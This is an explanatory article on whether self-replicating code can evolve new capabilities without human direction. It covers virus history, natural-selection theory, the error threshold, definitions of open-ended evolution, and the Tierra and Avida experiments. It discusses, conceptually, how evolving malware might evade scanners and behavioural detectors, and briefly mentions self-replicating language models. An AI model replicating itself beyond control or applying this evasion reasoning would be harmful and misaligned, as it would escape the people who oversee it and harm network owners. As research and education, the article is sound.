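# Can self-replicating code evolve new capabilities in open networks without human direction?

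## What the question asks

Self-replicating code is software that makes working copies of itself. People have written these self-replicators since at least 1961, first as games and experiments and later, in far greater numbers, as computer viruses and worms. Some researchers have argued that a self-replicator loose on a network could develop abilities nobody designed, much as living things developed sight and flight. Others think this very unlikely. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a fair amount of it comes from people using "evolve" to mean different things, so it helps to define the terms first.

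### Viruses, worms and open networks

Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, distinguishes viruses from worms by how they spread. A virus is a fragment of code, then typically 200 to 4,000 bytes long, that inserts itself into other programs and runs when they run. A worm is an independent program that moves between machines over network connections without altering other programs. The first worms, described in 1982 by John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, moved between workstations to reclaim file space and deliver mail. The Internet Worm of November 1988 clogged thousands of machines. Viruses were more common at first, but worms overtook them as networks grew, according to Chen and Robert in *The Evolution of Viruses and Worms*. Both are relevant to the question of evolution because both copy themselves.

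An open network, such as the internet, is one whose machines belong to many owners, with nobody in charge of the whole. Information on it can travel further than any one owner intends. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) points out that if A shares files with B and B shares files with C, information can pass from A to C, whether or not B realises it. An open network also has defenders who react. When a new virus appears, antivirus firms study it and add its pattern to their scanners, so its copies then face conditions that its author may not have foreseen.

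### The three conditions for natural selection

Lewontin (1970), in *The units of selection*, boiled Darwin's argument down to three principles: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to take after their parents in this respect. Nothing in that list requires cells or DNA. Lewontin was writing about organisms, though, and could take reproduction for granted. For programs it has to go on the list, which then looks like this:

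- The program makes copies, and the copies can make copies in their turn.
- Copies sometimes differ from the original, and their own copies keep the difference.
- Some variants leave more copies than others because of how they differ.

All of these conditions must hold at the same time. Lewontin later called his version "necessary as well as sufficient conditions for evolution by natural selection" (1985, quoted in the philosophy of biology chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*).

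Software can meet some of the conditions but miss another. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, gives the example of bus schedules, which planners often improve with a computer version of selection. The schedules vary and the better ones survive, but they cannot copy themselves. A language model that copies its own parameter file makes an exact copy, so there is no variation for selection to act on. Hintze also bred small language models whose copying did produce errors. One of them had an error in a comment, which is text the computer never executes. All 20 of its offspring inherited the error, as did all 20 offspring of one of those. The change was heritable, but it provided no advantage for selection to favour.

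Computers routinely copy files perfectly, whereas cells cannot avoid errors when they copy their genes. A self-replicating program on an ordinary computer therefore starts out making many copies with hardly any variation among them.

### Where changes in software come from

Software changes all the time, of course, and most of the change has nothing to do with natural selection.

Author revision is when people change a program's code, as when a bank's developers add a button to its app and send out an update. Runtime adaptation is when a program adjusts its behaviour to its situation while it runs. A navigation app does this when it steers a driver round a traffic jam, finding a new route with an ability it already had. Heritable change is a change that a program passes on to its copies. Everyday software offers few examples, but hand-copied recipes can change in a similar way. If a cook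 copying a recipe card writes two teaspoons of salt instead of one, everyone who copies from the new card gets the saltier version.

One early game shows all of this. In August 1961 Vyssotsky, a programmer at Bell Laboratories, invented a game in which small programs copied themselves inside one computer's memory and tried to wipe each other out, while an "umpire" program tracked which program held which part of memory. Bell Laboratories' *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs* (1971) is a letter in which Vyssotsky and two other players, McIlroy and Morris, look back on the game. After each game the players circulated their programs so that everyone could study them and improve their own, which is author revision. Morris then wrote a program that used runtime adaptation. It attacked a rival at some small distance from the rival's edge, used the same distance on the next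 rival if the attack worked, and tried another if it failed. New copies started with a distance that had worked, so the adaptation was heritable.

Morris's program was so lethal that it ended the game within a couple of weeks. Its copies could inherit only one number, though, and Morris had decided in advance what that number was for. The original flyer described the contest as a game of "survival and (hopefully) evolution", but most of the evolution came from the players' own thinking.

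The answer is yes only if heritable changes accumulate without a person choosing which to keep, so a single lucky accident would not settle much. Programmers can revise code for decades and produce remarkable programs, but that is engineering, and it stops when they stop. Runtime adaptation uses responses the code already contained at release, and unless copies inherit the result, each new copy starts again from the same place. Inherited changes persist, so small accidents can add up to something elaborate.

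The condition that nobody does the choosing is needed because people can select among things that inherit traits, as dog breeders do. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) deals with AI systems that design their successors. Even there, at least at first, people will help direct evolution by deciding which systems get computing resources and hence which lineages (lines of descent) grow.

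It seems right to count selection by antivirus firms as undirected, even though people at those firms decide which programs to delete. They are trying to delete every variant, so if one spreads because the scanners missed it, nobody picked it, just as a farmer who sprays a field doesn't pick the weeds that survive.

### Changing looks and changing function

How much a program varies is a poor guide to whether it is gaining new capabilities, because the variation may be cosmetic (changing only how the code looks) rather than functional (changing what it does). Polymorphic viruses, the newest class when Spafford was writing, change the code of every copy so that a scanner looking for a fixed pattern of bytes will miss it. These viruses vary enormously, but Spafford refused to call this evolution because the random changes affect structure and never function, and because a person devised the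 scheme that generates them.

A polymorphic virus disguises each copy differently, but the thousandth copy can do exactly what the first could. The disguises also don't improve on one another where each copy gets a new one at random, because a copy can't pass on a disguise that happens to work well. A scanner that recognises what the virus does will catch every copy equally, as *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) points out, so the variety gives no copy an advantage over the others.

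Cosmetic variation can be hard to tell from functional variation. Cohen proved that no procedure can decide, for every pair of versions of a program, whether the two are equivalent. If such a procedure existed, someone could write two versions that each run it on the pair, then behave differently if the result is "equivalent" and alike if the result is "different", so the result would be wrong either way. The proof rules out a universal test, but someone can still examine two particular viruses and find that one does something the other cannot.

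### What would count as an undesigned capability

An undesigned capability is a new function that no author wrote in or asked for and that later copies inherit. This definition resembles a standard that the biologist Thomas Ray set for artificial life. In *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology* (1995), he wanted self-replicators to evolve structures or processes "not designed-in or pre-conceived by the creator". Some cases are hard to classify under this definition.

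A copying error can hide a virus from scanners. Iliopoulos and colleagues describe a damaged copy of a Windows virus, W95/CIH, that most scanners missed. The damage fell on code the virus did not need, so it could still replicate. No person made the change, a copy could pass it on, and it helped the virus. But it affected only whether scanners recognised the virus, and did not enable the virus to do anything new. Under the definition, this is a useful cosmetic change, not an undesigned capability.

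The CIH case shows that an accident in real malware can give selection something to act on. A biologist could fairly call the result an adaptation, like the coloring of a moth that happens to match the bark it sits on. But the advantage lasts only until antivirus firms add the new pattern to their scanners, and the virus can do nothing it couldn't do before. If further accidents had left it doing something new, the case would count as evolving a new capability.

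A program built to search for new functions can meet the definition, depending on how its variants are selected. If the author sets a goal and has the computer score each variant against it, the search is directed and does not meet the definition, because the author asked for the result, even if the solution is a surprise. Morris's program fails for much the same reason, since Morris had fixed what the program would search for. But if the author builds only the means of variation, and variants spread or vanish according to how well they copy themselves, a function that appears this way can count, even though the author designed the search.

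Ray drew the line in roughly the same place. He argued that when a simulator selects by preset criteria, the programs are not free to invent their own standards of success, and that such selection "can never be as creative as natural selection". The "never" is more a conviction than a finding, but the distinction, which in practice depends on who set the goal, is usable without it.

### Early history of the idea

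The idea is older than computer viruses. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to know how complicated machines could evolve from simpler ones, and he designed a self-reproducing machine that could withstand some mutations and pass them on. According to *Digital Genesis* (2015), nobody ran the design on a computer before he died in 1957.

Cohen applied the idea to viruses. He conceived his first one in November 1983 for a computer security seminar. His adviser, Leonard Adleman, supplied the name, and says in *Darwin Turing Dawkins* (2024) that he thought of the things stored in computers as analogues of genes. Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include "a possibly evolved copy of itself". He also sketched how selection might work. No defence stops every virus and no virus beats every defence, so if neither side changed,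 some fixed set of survivors would remain. If programs do change, those that become harder to attack are more likely to survive, but Cohen thought the eventual outcome was unclear in all but the simplest circumstances. He dismissed the chance of a virus arising spontaneously, comparing it to monkeys at keyboards.

However, Cohen used "evolve" loosely. Under his definition, a compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's text into a runnable program, counted as a virus when it compiled a new version of itself, even though the programmer wrote the changes. His first worked example of an evolving virus varied its text but kept doing the same job.

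Paul-Michael Agapow asked in the title of a 1993 chapter whether evolution in computer viruses was inevitable. One standard objection was that programs are brittle, so a random change to a working one will almost certainly break it. In *Computational Brittleness and the Evolution of Computer Viruses*, Agapow (1996) looked for similarities between sequences of working code and concluded that programs are far less brittle than people had supposed. A new virus arising from nothing still looked unlikely, but the evolution of existing ones looked feasible. This evidence is indirect, since it suggests that working programs lie closer together than expected but doesn't show that any virus had ever changed from one into another.

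Spafford (1991), in *Computer Viruses*, first raised the question at a workshop on artificial life in Santa Fe in February 1990. Spafford's 1994 paper checks viruses against a list of properties that other researchers had associated with life. Viruses did well on some, such as carrying a stored description of themselves, but Spafford found that no computer virus evolved in the usual sense of the word.

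By then there were several thousand known computer viruses, some with more than a dozen variants. The variants could differ by two or three instructions or in how they activated and replicated. Spafford sorted viruses into five "generations" of rising sophistication. But the changes appeared to come from programmers, who altered the code to get past antivirus software or to do a different kind of damage. In one case that looked a little more like biology, two strains of a Macintosh virus interacted to form infections unlike either parent, though these were usually sterile.

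Spafford thought it conceivable that someone could program a virus to evolve, but he expected it to be many orders of magnitude larger than most of the programs it would infect, and so unlikely to run on enough machines. He gave no calculation for that estimate, and Iliopoulos and colleagues later argued that the concept was relatively simple. The finding about existing viruses is better supported. It was based on the specimens then in circulation, and Ray, who was eager to see programs evolve, agreed a year later that viruses and worms could replicate "but fortunately, not" evolve.

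Evidence since then comes from evolutionary theory, experiments in purpose-built digital worlds and on ordinary software, and the record of real malware families. The most recent work adds language models, which can write the variations or control the copying program themselves. Forecasters have used all of this to argue about what could happen on the open internet.

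## Theory: what evolution and open-endedness require

A program that copies itself meets only the first condition for natural selection. Whether it can meet the others depends on how often it makes copying errors and on what the faulty copies can still do. Biologists have theories about both, and simple arithmetic is enough to apply much of them to software.

### Why copying is not enough

Suppose, for illustration, that a computer gets one bit wrong in every 10^15 it copies, and nothing corrects the mistake. A 1 MB program is 8 million bits long, so about one copy in 125 million would differ from its parent. A worm of that size that copied itself to 125 million machines would produce one mutant on average, and that mutant would probably be broken.

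Copying errors may be more common in practice, because buggy software also damages files. Iliopoulos and colleagues mention a bug in Microsoft Word that randomly corrupted macro viruses, which live inside documents, and created thousands of variants. But a bug like that produces mutations only until someone fixes it.

Adding copying errors doesn't guarantee evolution either. LaBar, Adami and Hintze tested this in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) using Avida, a simulated computer in which small programs copy themselves with occasional random mistakes. They generated 3 billion random programs, found 170 that could replicate, and let each one evolve for 1,000 generations in populations of 3,600. Most more than doubled their fitness, meaning how fast they reproduced. About 3% did not, and LaBar and colleagues called these evolutionarily sterile.

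The 97% success rate is limited evidence about other code because Avida's designers built its language for evolution, and the same paper cites computer viruses as replicators that seem unable to evolve. A second test may be more telling, since it suggests that a program can copy itself competently and still be a poor starting point for evolution. All 58 random replicators that were 15 instructions long evolved at least one new logical function in at least one of their ten runs. The hand-written replicator of the same length did so in only one run, the worst record in the group.

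### The error threshold

Copying can also be too sloppy. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out a limit that biologists call the error threshold. In its simplest form, the fittest type in a population persists only if

σ × Q > 1

where σ is the number of copies it makes for each copy an average competitor makes, and Q is the chance that a copy is perfect. A type that reproduces twice as fast as its rivals can afford to spoil almost half its copies. If it spoils more than half, its rivals outgrow it, and selection can't save it however good it was.

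Q falls quickly as programs get longer, because each added instruction can be miscopied. If each instruction in a 1,000-instruction program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a copying error, about 90% of the copies are perfect, and the program needs a reproductive advantage of about 11% over its rivals to persist. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, only 37% are perfect, and the program must reproduce 2.7 times as fast as its rivals. At 1 in 100, it must reproduce more than 23,000 times as fast.

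Ordinary software is at the opposite extreme, with 8 errors per billion copies. Q is so close to 1 that the threshold is not a danger, but selection has almost no variation to act on. Evolution needs an error rate between these extremes. Experimenters can choose the rate, but in the wild it depends on the program's author and surroundings.

### Harmless changes and brittle code

The effects of mutations matter as much as their frequency. A neutral mutation is a random change that doesn't affect a program's ability to work and reproduce. Useful mutations are rare, and some are useful only after earlier neutral ones, so a lineage usually has to survive many useless mutations before a useful one occurs.

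If 30% of random changes are harmless and a lineage picks up one change per generation, about one lineage in 400 survives five generations (0.3^5 ≈ 0.0024). If only 0.3% are harmless, about one in 4 trillion does (0.003^5 ≈ 2.4 × 10^-13).

The lower figure has some experimental support. In *Design of Evolvable Computer Languages*, Ofria, Adami and Collier (2002) ran self-replicating programs in a version of redcode, the language of a programming game called Core War. Over 99.7% of changes to the code that the programs executed were harmful, and nearly all the rest were neutral. Ofria and his colleagues ran 100 trials of at least 2,000 generations each and found no beneficial mutations after the first 70 generations in any of them. Ray had already suggested that redcode is brittle because an instruction has to fit the values it works on, and random changes to either rarely leave a pair that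 makes sense.

The five-in-a-row calculation overstates the effect of brittleness, however, because it applies when changes come so fast that a lineage has no time to multiply between them. If the survivors of each change can breed back to full numbers before the next, a population needs about 330 mutants to find one harmless change at the 0.3% rate, and about 1,700 to find five. At the 30% rate, it needs about 17 to find five. Brittleness therefore slows this search by a factor of 100, compared with 10 billion in the simpler calculation. Near-perfect copying adds a further delay. At one mutant per 125 million copies, producing 1,700 mutants would take more than 200 billion copies.

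More neutrality isn't always better, because if no change to a program made any difference, no change could improve it. Wagner (2005), in *Robustness, evolvability, and neutrality*, asked whether living systems that tolerate mutations well are more or less able to acquire new properties, given that more of their mutations have no effect. Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010) say the relationship is complex because a neutral mutation can change which new forms the next mutation can produce. A population that tolerates mutations can therefore look uniform while holding many different starting points for further change.

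Ray (1996) complained that no theory connected the structure of a programming language to how well programs in it evolve, so engineers who evolved software had no guide to which languages would work.

### The argument that malware could evolve

At a Virus Bulletin conference in 2008, Iliopoulos, Adami and Ször combined these ideas to argue that malware could evolve new functions on its own. Given enough neutrality and enough opportunities in the malware's surroundings, they argued, complex adaptive behaviour becomes "an expected result rather than an improbability". They predicted that if malware could evolve in this way, security tools that monitor how programs behave "would quickly become ineffective". Their case is an argument from biology and from experiments with digital organisms, not the theoretical proof they called it, and its conclusion depends on whether its premises are true.

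**Short generations.** Iliopoulos and colleagues argue that evolution need not take geological ages. They cite a 36-year experiment in which lizards developed new valves in the gut, and a strain of *E. coli* bacteria that gained the ability to feed on citrate after about 31,500 generations. They say a computer virus could go through that many generations within weeks at most.

The lizards and bacteria show that major changes needn't take millions of years. The timetable for computer viruses is less well supported. To fit 31,500 generations into four weeks, a virus would have to complete one about every 77 seconds. Some worms have spread that fast, but a population that doubles every generation passes 4 billion copies after 32 generations, and from then on new copies can appear only after old ones disappear. Also, if every copy were exact, the virus would be unchanged after 31,500 generations.

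According to the paper, selection on malware should be much stronger than selection in nature, because security software deletes what it recognises. This seems right, and strong selection would help a useful variant take over quickly once it existed. But it can also eliminate the intermediate forms needed to evolve a complicated new ability. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, treat the requirement an organism must meet to reproduce as one of evolution's "delicate levers", and say that little is known about how to use them.

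Scanners also select only for evading detection, so they would give no advantage to a variant that gained an unrelated ability. Iliopoulos and colleagues expect malware to have higher mutation rates than organisms, but ordinary copying introduces almost no errors. Mutations would have to come from another source, and the error threshold limits how many a program can tolerate.

**Neutral mutations.** The paper gives 10% to 40% as the ideal share of neutral mutations, and notes that biological proteins fall in the same range. That range may be ideal, but evolution doesn't seem to require starting within it. The hand-written ancestor in the Avida experiments by Ofria and colleagues tolerated only 0.5% of single changes, yet its descendants evolved and became far more tolerant. The redcode programs tolerated slightly less than 0.3% and made no evolutionary progress. The two measurements aren't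 exactly alike, but they are close enough to suggest that the starting percentage didn't determine which programs succeeded. Where the surviving changes lead probably matters more.

**Brittle machine code.** Iliopoulos and colleagues accept that random changes to machine code would almost never produce a new function. They cite Ofria and colleagues for the claim that ordinary PC code tolerates mutations in only a fraction of a percent of its length. A similar figure was measured for redcode running on a simulated machine, but that is weak evidence about PCs. Agapow's comparison of code sequences had already suggested that code tolerates more mutations, and later experiments on ordinary software found many more harmless changes.

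**Reusing working code.** To get around brittleness, the paper proposes that malware take in whole pieces of working code, much as bacteria pick up genes from one another. It argues that such a change is far more likely than a random edit to be neutral, and would very occasionally be beneficial.

This premise is the most interesting and has the least evidence behind it. Adding a working part to a program is often harmless because nothing uses the part, but then the part isn't useful either. Ofria and colleagues left changes to unexecuted code out of their count for this reason, calling them trivial. To be useful, the new part has to run at the right moment and produce something the rest of the program can work with, which brings back some of the brittleness. Bacteria manage this with genes that share a common chemistry. One could measure how often programs would manage it, but the paper offers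 examples and analogies instead of a rate.

Iliopoulos and colleagues left open whether any defence would work against evolving malware. They also thought that evolution might mostly produce harmless forms, as it often does in biology, and that the variants might keep some common features that defenders could learn to detect. They reported that nobody had yet seen malware that changed its own function by design from one generation to the next, and that the few attempts to build it had failed.

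The premises about time and selection are plausible, but time and selection achieve little without variation. The argument therefore depends mainly on a good supply of changes that leave a program working and sometimes improve it.

### What "open-ended" means

Even if malware gained new functions this way, it might stop after one or two. Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, argues that variation, heredity and selection are enough for a limited kind of evolution but not for open-ended evolution, which keeps producing creative solutions. A self-replicator could therefore acquire a capability nobody designed without being open-ended. The stronger claim, that software might keep gaining abilities as living things have, does require open-endedness, and researchers have never agreed on how to define it.

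Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, tried to make it measurable. They divide an evolving system into components, such as genotypes or families of species, and give each component a counter that goes up by one for every unit of time it survives. From the counters they calculate three statistics:

- Diversity is the number of components present.
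- Mean activity is the total of all the counters divided by the diversity.
- New activity is the amount contributed by components that have only just survived long enough to suggest that they are useful.

A component of an evolving system is probably adaptive if it lasts longer than chance would allow. The threshold comes from a "neutral shadow" of the system, a simulation in which births and deaths happen at the same times but the individuals are picked at random. A system has unbounded evolutionary activity if its diversity keeps growing, new activity stays above zero and mean activity levels off. The fossil record met these criteria, but Echo, a simulated ecosystem that had seemed a promising candidate, did not.

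The method's main weakness is that the researcher has to choose the components in advance. If a component stays in place but its function changes, the counters don't register the change, and a new function is what matters for an undesigned capability.

By 2015 the field had largely given up on a single definition of open-ended evolution. In *Open-Ended Evolution* (2016), Taylor, Bedau and colleagues report on a workshop in York where the participants concluded that several kinds are worth studying. They distinguished observable signs of open-ended evolution, which they called hallmarks, from the mechanisms that might cause them. One group of hallmarks involves a continuing supply of new adaptations, new kinds of entity, or improvements in the ability to evolve, so a single new adaptation doesn't count. Another involves growing complexity, either in the organisms or in how they interact.

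One participant, Alastair Channon, described how easily a system can meet a loose definition of open-endedness. If strings of bits can grow and the environment favours longer ones, the system will produce new adaptive traits forever, but all of them will be longer strings. Channon's own simulation, Geb, passed the activity test, yet its behaviours became harder to discern as it ran. Some participants suspected that existing simulations only need more time and space, while others suspected that a mechanism is missing. No finite run can settle this completely, because a measure that has grown so far may still level off later.

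Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, were after causes. They proposed four conditions:

1. Individuals must do something nontrivial before they can reproduce.
2. New individuals must create new ways of meeting that requirement, as trees made giraffes possible.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
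4. Nothing in the way the system represents individuals should cap their size or complexity.

They tested the second condition in Chromaria, a simulated world of coloured creatures that can reproduce only after settling somewhere that matches their own colours. Settled creatures normally become part of the scenery, which gives later ones new places to match. In the control runs, the creatures couldn't sense one another, so the only places available were those present at the start. After 50,000 reproductions, the creatures' movements were spread about three times as widely in the normal runs as in the controls in one of the two worlds tested, and two and a half times as widely in the other.

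The result fits the theory but is only weak evidence for it. Creatures with fewer places to settle will naturally spread out less, and 50,000 reproductions can't show that anything continues indefinitely. Soros and Stanley left the other three conditions for later experiments and didn't claim that all four together would be sufficient.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) gives a more recent definition that does not involve evolution. It calls a system open-ended if what it produces is both novel and learnable to some observer. Novel means that if the observer stopped learning today, the system would always go on to produce something harder to predict than anything before. Learnable means that the more of the system's past the observer has seen, the better they can predict what comes next.

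Requiring both novelty and learnability rules out two kinds of noise. A television showing random static is learnable, since a viewer soon knows what static looks like, but after that it offers nothing novel. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new channels, it stays novel but isn't learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

The definition depends heavily on the observer. A system that produces aircraft designs might be open-ended to an engineering student, who can learn from them, but not to a mouse, which can't understand them, or to a superintelligent alien, which would find nothing new in them. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts the definition but acknowledges that this dependence makes it subjective. The definition also includes systems that pursue a goal people chose. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo,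 DeepMind's Go-playing program, because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from, even though its goal was always to win at Go. A directed search can therefore be open-ended in this sense, so meeting the definition doesn't show that capabilities can evolve without human direction.

### One model, several verdicts

A simple model shows how much these accounts differ. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999), Maley tried to pass the activity test with as simple a model as possible. In his third model, each square of a 256 by 256 grid holds a "host", a string of 32 bits that never changes. "Parasites" are also 32-bit strings, and their fitness is the number of bits that match their host. When a parasite reproduces, there is a 1 in 10 chance that one of its bits flips. It can replace a neighbour whose fitness is no higher than its own would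 be on that host, and occasionally it spreads to a host that has no parasite. Maley started with one parasite that matched none of its host's bits, and stopped when half the hosts had parasites.

Diversity and new activity both rose throughout. When the runs ended, new activity was still below that of the neutral shadow, but the shadow's was falling. Maley extrapolated that the model's new activity would overtake the shadow's, and judged that the model had unbounded evolutionary activity. He then wrote that "no one would be satisfied" with it as an open-ended system.

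| Account | Is the model open-ended? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bedau and colleagues | More or less | Diversity and new activity keep growing while there is room. Mean activity grows too, which it doesn't in the fossil record. |
| Taylor and colleagues | In one sense only | It keeps producing better-matched parasites, but they never become more complex. |
| Soros and Stanley | No | The hosts are fixed, the parasites make no decisions and the strings can't get longer. |
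| Hughes and colleagues | Depends on the observer | Maley, who knew the rules, thought its products would never surprise us. |

Maley's complaint seems fair, and it matters for software on a network. Even a count limited to variants that selection has favoured could rise for years without any of them being able to do anything new.

### Formal work from 2025 and 2026

López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) write in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* that there is still no consensus on what open-endedness requires. They propose a measure, Ω, of whether a system keeps moving from one lasting pattern of behaviour to another. Ω is zero for a system that settles into a single repeating cycle or produces pure noise.

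López-Díaz and colleagues calculated Ω for simulated networks of 100 on/off switches, each of which follows a rule about the states of other switches. They ran 1,000 networks at each level of connectivity for a million steps. Networks that sometimes swapped one whole set of rules for another did well under some conditions, as did networks whose rules depended on context. Random changes to individual rules did consistently badly because they wiped out the stable patterns. This resembles the error threshold, although nothing in these networks reproduces or undergoes selection. The list of switches is fixed in advance, so they offer Ω as a sign of one aspect of open-endedness, not as a test for all of it.

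Their paper also draws on a proof that, in systems with infinitely many possible states, open-ended evolution requires undecidability. Roughly, this means no single procedure could work out in advance everything such an open-ended system will adapt to do. Real computers have finite memory, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to them. But it suggests that if software ever became open-ended, nobody could list its future abilities by inspecting the code.

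Another formal definition, by Adams and colleagues, is based on repetition. A sealed system with finitely many states must eventually repeat one. As *PEPA* (2026), a paper about self-directed robots, summarises the definition, part of a larger system is unbounded if its states or its rules go longer without repeating than they could in an equivalent isolated system. Open networks can meet this definition more easily than sealed simulations, because outside input can keep a program from repeating itself. However, the definition is not demanding, since a program that only recorded the weather might meet it.

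Other writers ask whether a system can change its own repertoire. Wolfgang Banzhaf distinguishes variation within a model of a system from novelty that requires changing the model. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) follows Banzhaf and colleagues in counting only the second as open-ended. *A Matter of Time* (2026) similarly distinguishes an agent that adjusts settings within an existing repertoire from one that can change the rules and categories it works with. Copies of Morris's program from the 1961 game at Bell Laboratories inherited one number, so the program would be merely adaptive by this standard.

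Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object to the Hughes definition because a system can keep producing novel and learnable things without getting better at anything. They define the "bit-equivalent" of a level of reward as the least information about the environment that an agent needs to achieve it. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over time, grows in proportion to the time elapsed. In other words, there must always be more worth learning, and the agent must be able to learn it at a steady rate.

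Many familiar problems fail this test. Someone choosing among eight slot machines needs at most three bits to pick the best one, and learning more about the machines won't improve the choice. Zhu and Van Roy prove that the same kind of limit applies whenever the number of possible actions is finite. By analogy, a self-replicator that could only switch 1,000 ready-made functions on or off could use at most 1,000 bits of information about its surroundings, however long it ran. The analogy is loose because their theory covers a single learner rather than a reproducing population. It also wouldn't hold if the functions could combine into structures of any length.

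They also constructed an environment that does pass. It has infinitely many switches, and although most lower the reward when turned on, the agent can always do better by finding more of the good ones. Standard learning methods still failed. A method that considered all the switches at once could never settle on an action, and methods restricted to a fixed set of switches eventually ran out of useful things to learn. A modified version of one standard method did succeed. In this model, an agent with unlimited opportunities to improve would still reach a plateau if it never widened the set of actions it considered.

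## Experiments in purpose-built digital worlds

Ordinary computers copy programs so accurately that selection has little variation to act on, and many researchers expected almost any random change to ordinary code to break it. Those who wanted to watch programs evolve therefore built small artificial worlds with unreliable copying and a programming language in which random changes were less likely to be fatal. Programs in these worlds have repeatedly evolved functions that nobody wrote. How far that result applies to software on a network depends on how much the researchers' design contributed to it.

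### How the worlds work

Thomas Ray built the best-known early world, Tierra, at the University of Delaware. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) gives three reasons for not using the machine code of a real computer. Programs that evolved there might turn into viruses or worms that were hard to eradicate because they kept changing. They would also become obsolete along with the machine. Real machine code might also be too brittle to evolve at all. Ray therefore made Tierra a virtual computer, which is software that imitates a machine. The real computer running Tierra handles the programs inside it only as data.

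Most such worlds run on a similar cycle:

1. The researcher sets aside a block of memory and puts a self-replicating program in it. Tierra's block held 60,000 instructions.
2. The system runs each program for a short slice of time in turn, so programs compete for processor time.
3. Programs copy themselves one instruction at a time, and the system introduces occasional random errors.
4. When the memory is nearly full, the system deletes programs to make room. Tierra mostly deletes the oldest, but a program that keeps triggering errors goes sooner.

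Although nobody scores the programs, one that copies itself in fewer steps leaves more copies before the system deletes it, and its descendants gradually take up more of the memory.

Tierra made copying errors far more often than a normal computer does. It usually flipped one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions a program copied, so between 3% and 8% of the copies of an 80-instruction program contained an error.

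Ray also designed the language to tolerate errors. It has 32 instructions, and none of them includes a number. Redcode, the Core War language, has only about ten operations, but each comes with numbers attached, and Ray calculated that this makes about 10^11 different instructions. To find another piece of code, a Tierra program gives a short pattern instead of a numerical address, and the system looks for the nearest stretch of memory with the complementary pattern. Ray took this idea from proteins, which find one another by shape. Matching patterns lets a program grow or shrink without making all its internal references wrong.

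### Tierra's parasites

Ray started each run with a single "ancestor" program of 80 instructions. It located its own beginning and end, calculated its length, allocated a block of memory of that size, copied itself into the block and released the copy as a separate program. Ray had written it to debug the system and gave it no abilities beyond copying itself.

A single flipped bit could produce a parasite in Tierra. In the ancestor, one pattern labelled the copying routine and a slightly different one marked the end of the program. If a mutation turned the first into the second, the program measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring that lacked the copying routine. These offspring couldn't reproduce alone, but Tierra let programs read and run each other's code, and only prevented them from writing in each other's memory. When a 45-instruction program searched for a copying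 routine, it could find and use a neighbour's. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, which took less than an hour on Ray's laptop.

Some hosts of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to the parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite later overcame it. Next came what Ray called hyper-parasites. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control and replaces the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite spends its processor time copying the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct. After them came programs that could reproduce only when they had similar neighbours, and then cheats that exploited the cooperation between those neighbours.

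"Innovation was the surprising thing," Ray told Messenger, the University of Delaware's magazine, adding that he'd had no idea all these types would appear.

The hyper-parasites meet the definition of an undesigned capability. Nobody wrote or asked for their method of hijacking parasites, their copies inherited it, and they spread only because they were good at getting themselves copied. One of them differed from the ancestor by 19 instructions, so this wasn't a single lucky accident.

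The first parasites are less impressive. They had lost a function, and they survived because Ray's memory rules happened to let them use other programs' code for it. He hadn't planned for parasites, but in the world he built, changing a single bit could produce one. Almost everything that evolved in Tierra was a better way of getting copied, because programs there had nothing else to get better at.

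### Avida and the evolution of a complex function

In Avida, which dates from 1993, each program has its own memory and virtual processor, and it can get extra processor time by performing calculations. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study the old puzzle of how random changes can produce a feature that works only when many parts are in place.

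The researchers' test case was a logical function called EQU ("equals"), which compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's language contains only one logical instruction, NAND, which outputs a 0 if both of its inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise. A program has to carry out at least five NANDs in the right arrangement to compute EQU. The shortest program the researchers could write to do this had 19 instructions and couldn't copy itself.

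Each of the 50 populations began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction ancestor. Fifteen of its instructions did the copying, and the other 35 did nothing. The researchers rewarded nine logical functions by speeding up any program that performed them. The two simplest functions doubled a program's speed, and EQU, the hardest, multiplied it by 32. By the end of the runs, which lasted roughly 16,000 generations, 23 populations had evolved EQU.

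Lenski and colleagues then ran another 50 populations in which EQU was the only function rewarded. None of them evolved it, even though they produced more distinct programs on average (21.5 million, compared with 12.2 million in the original runs). In a third set of runs, the researchers withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, in 36 combinations. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations, or 34%, which is lower than the original 46%, but the difference could be due to chance. EQU therefore needed some simpler functions as stepping stones, but no particular one was essential.

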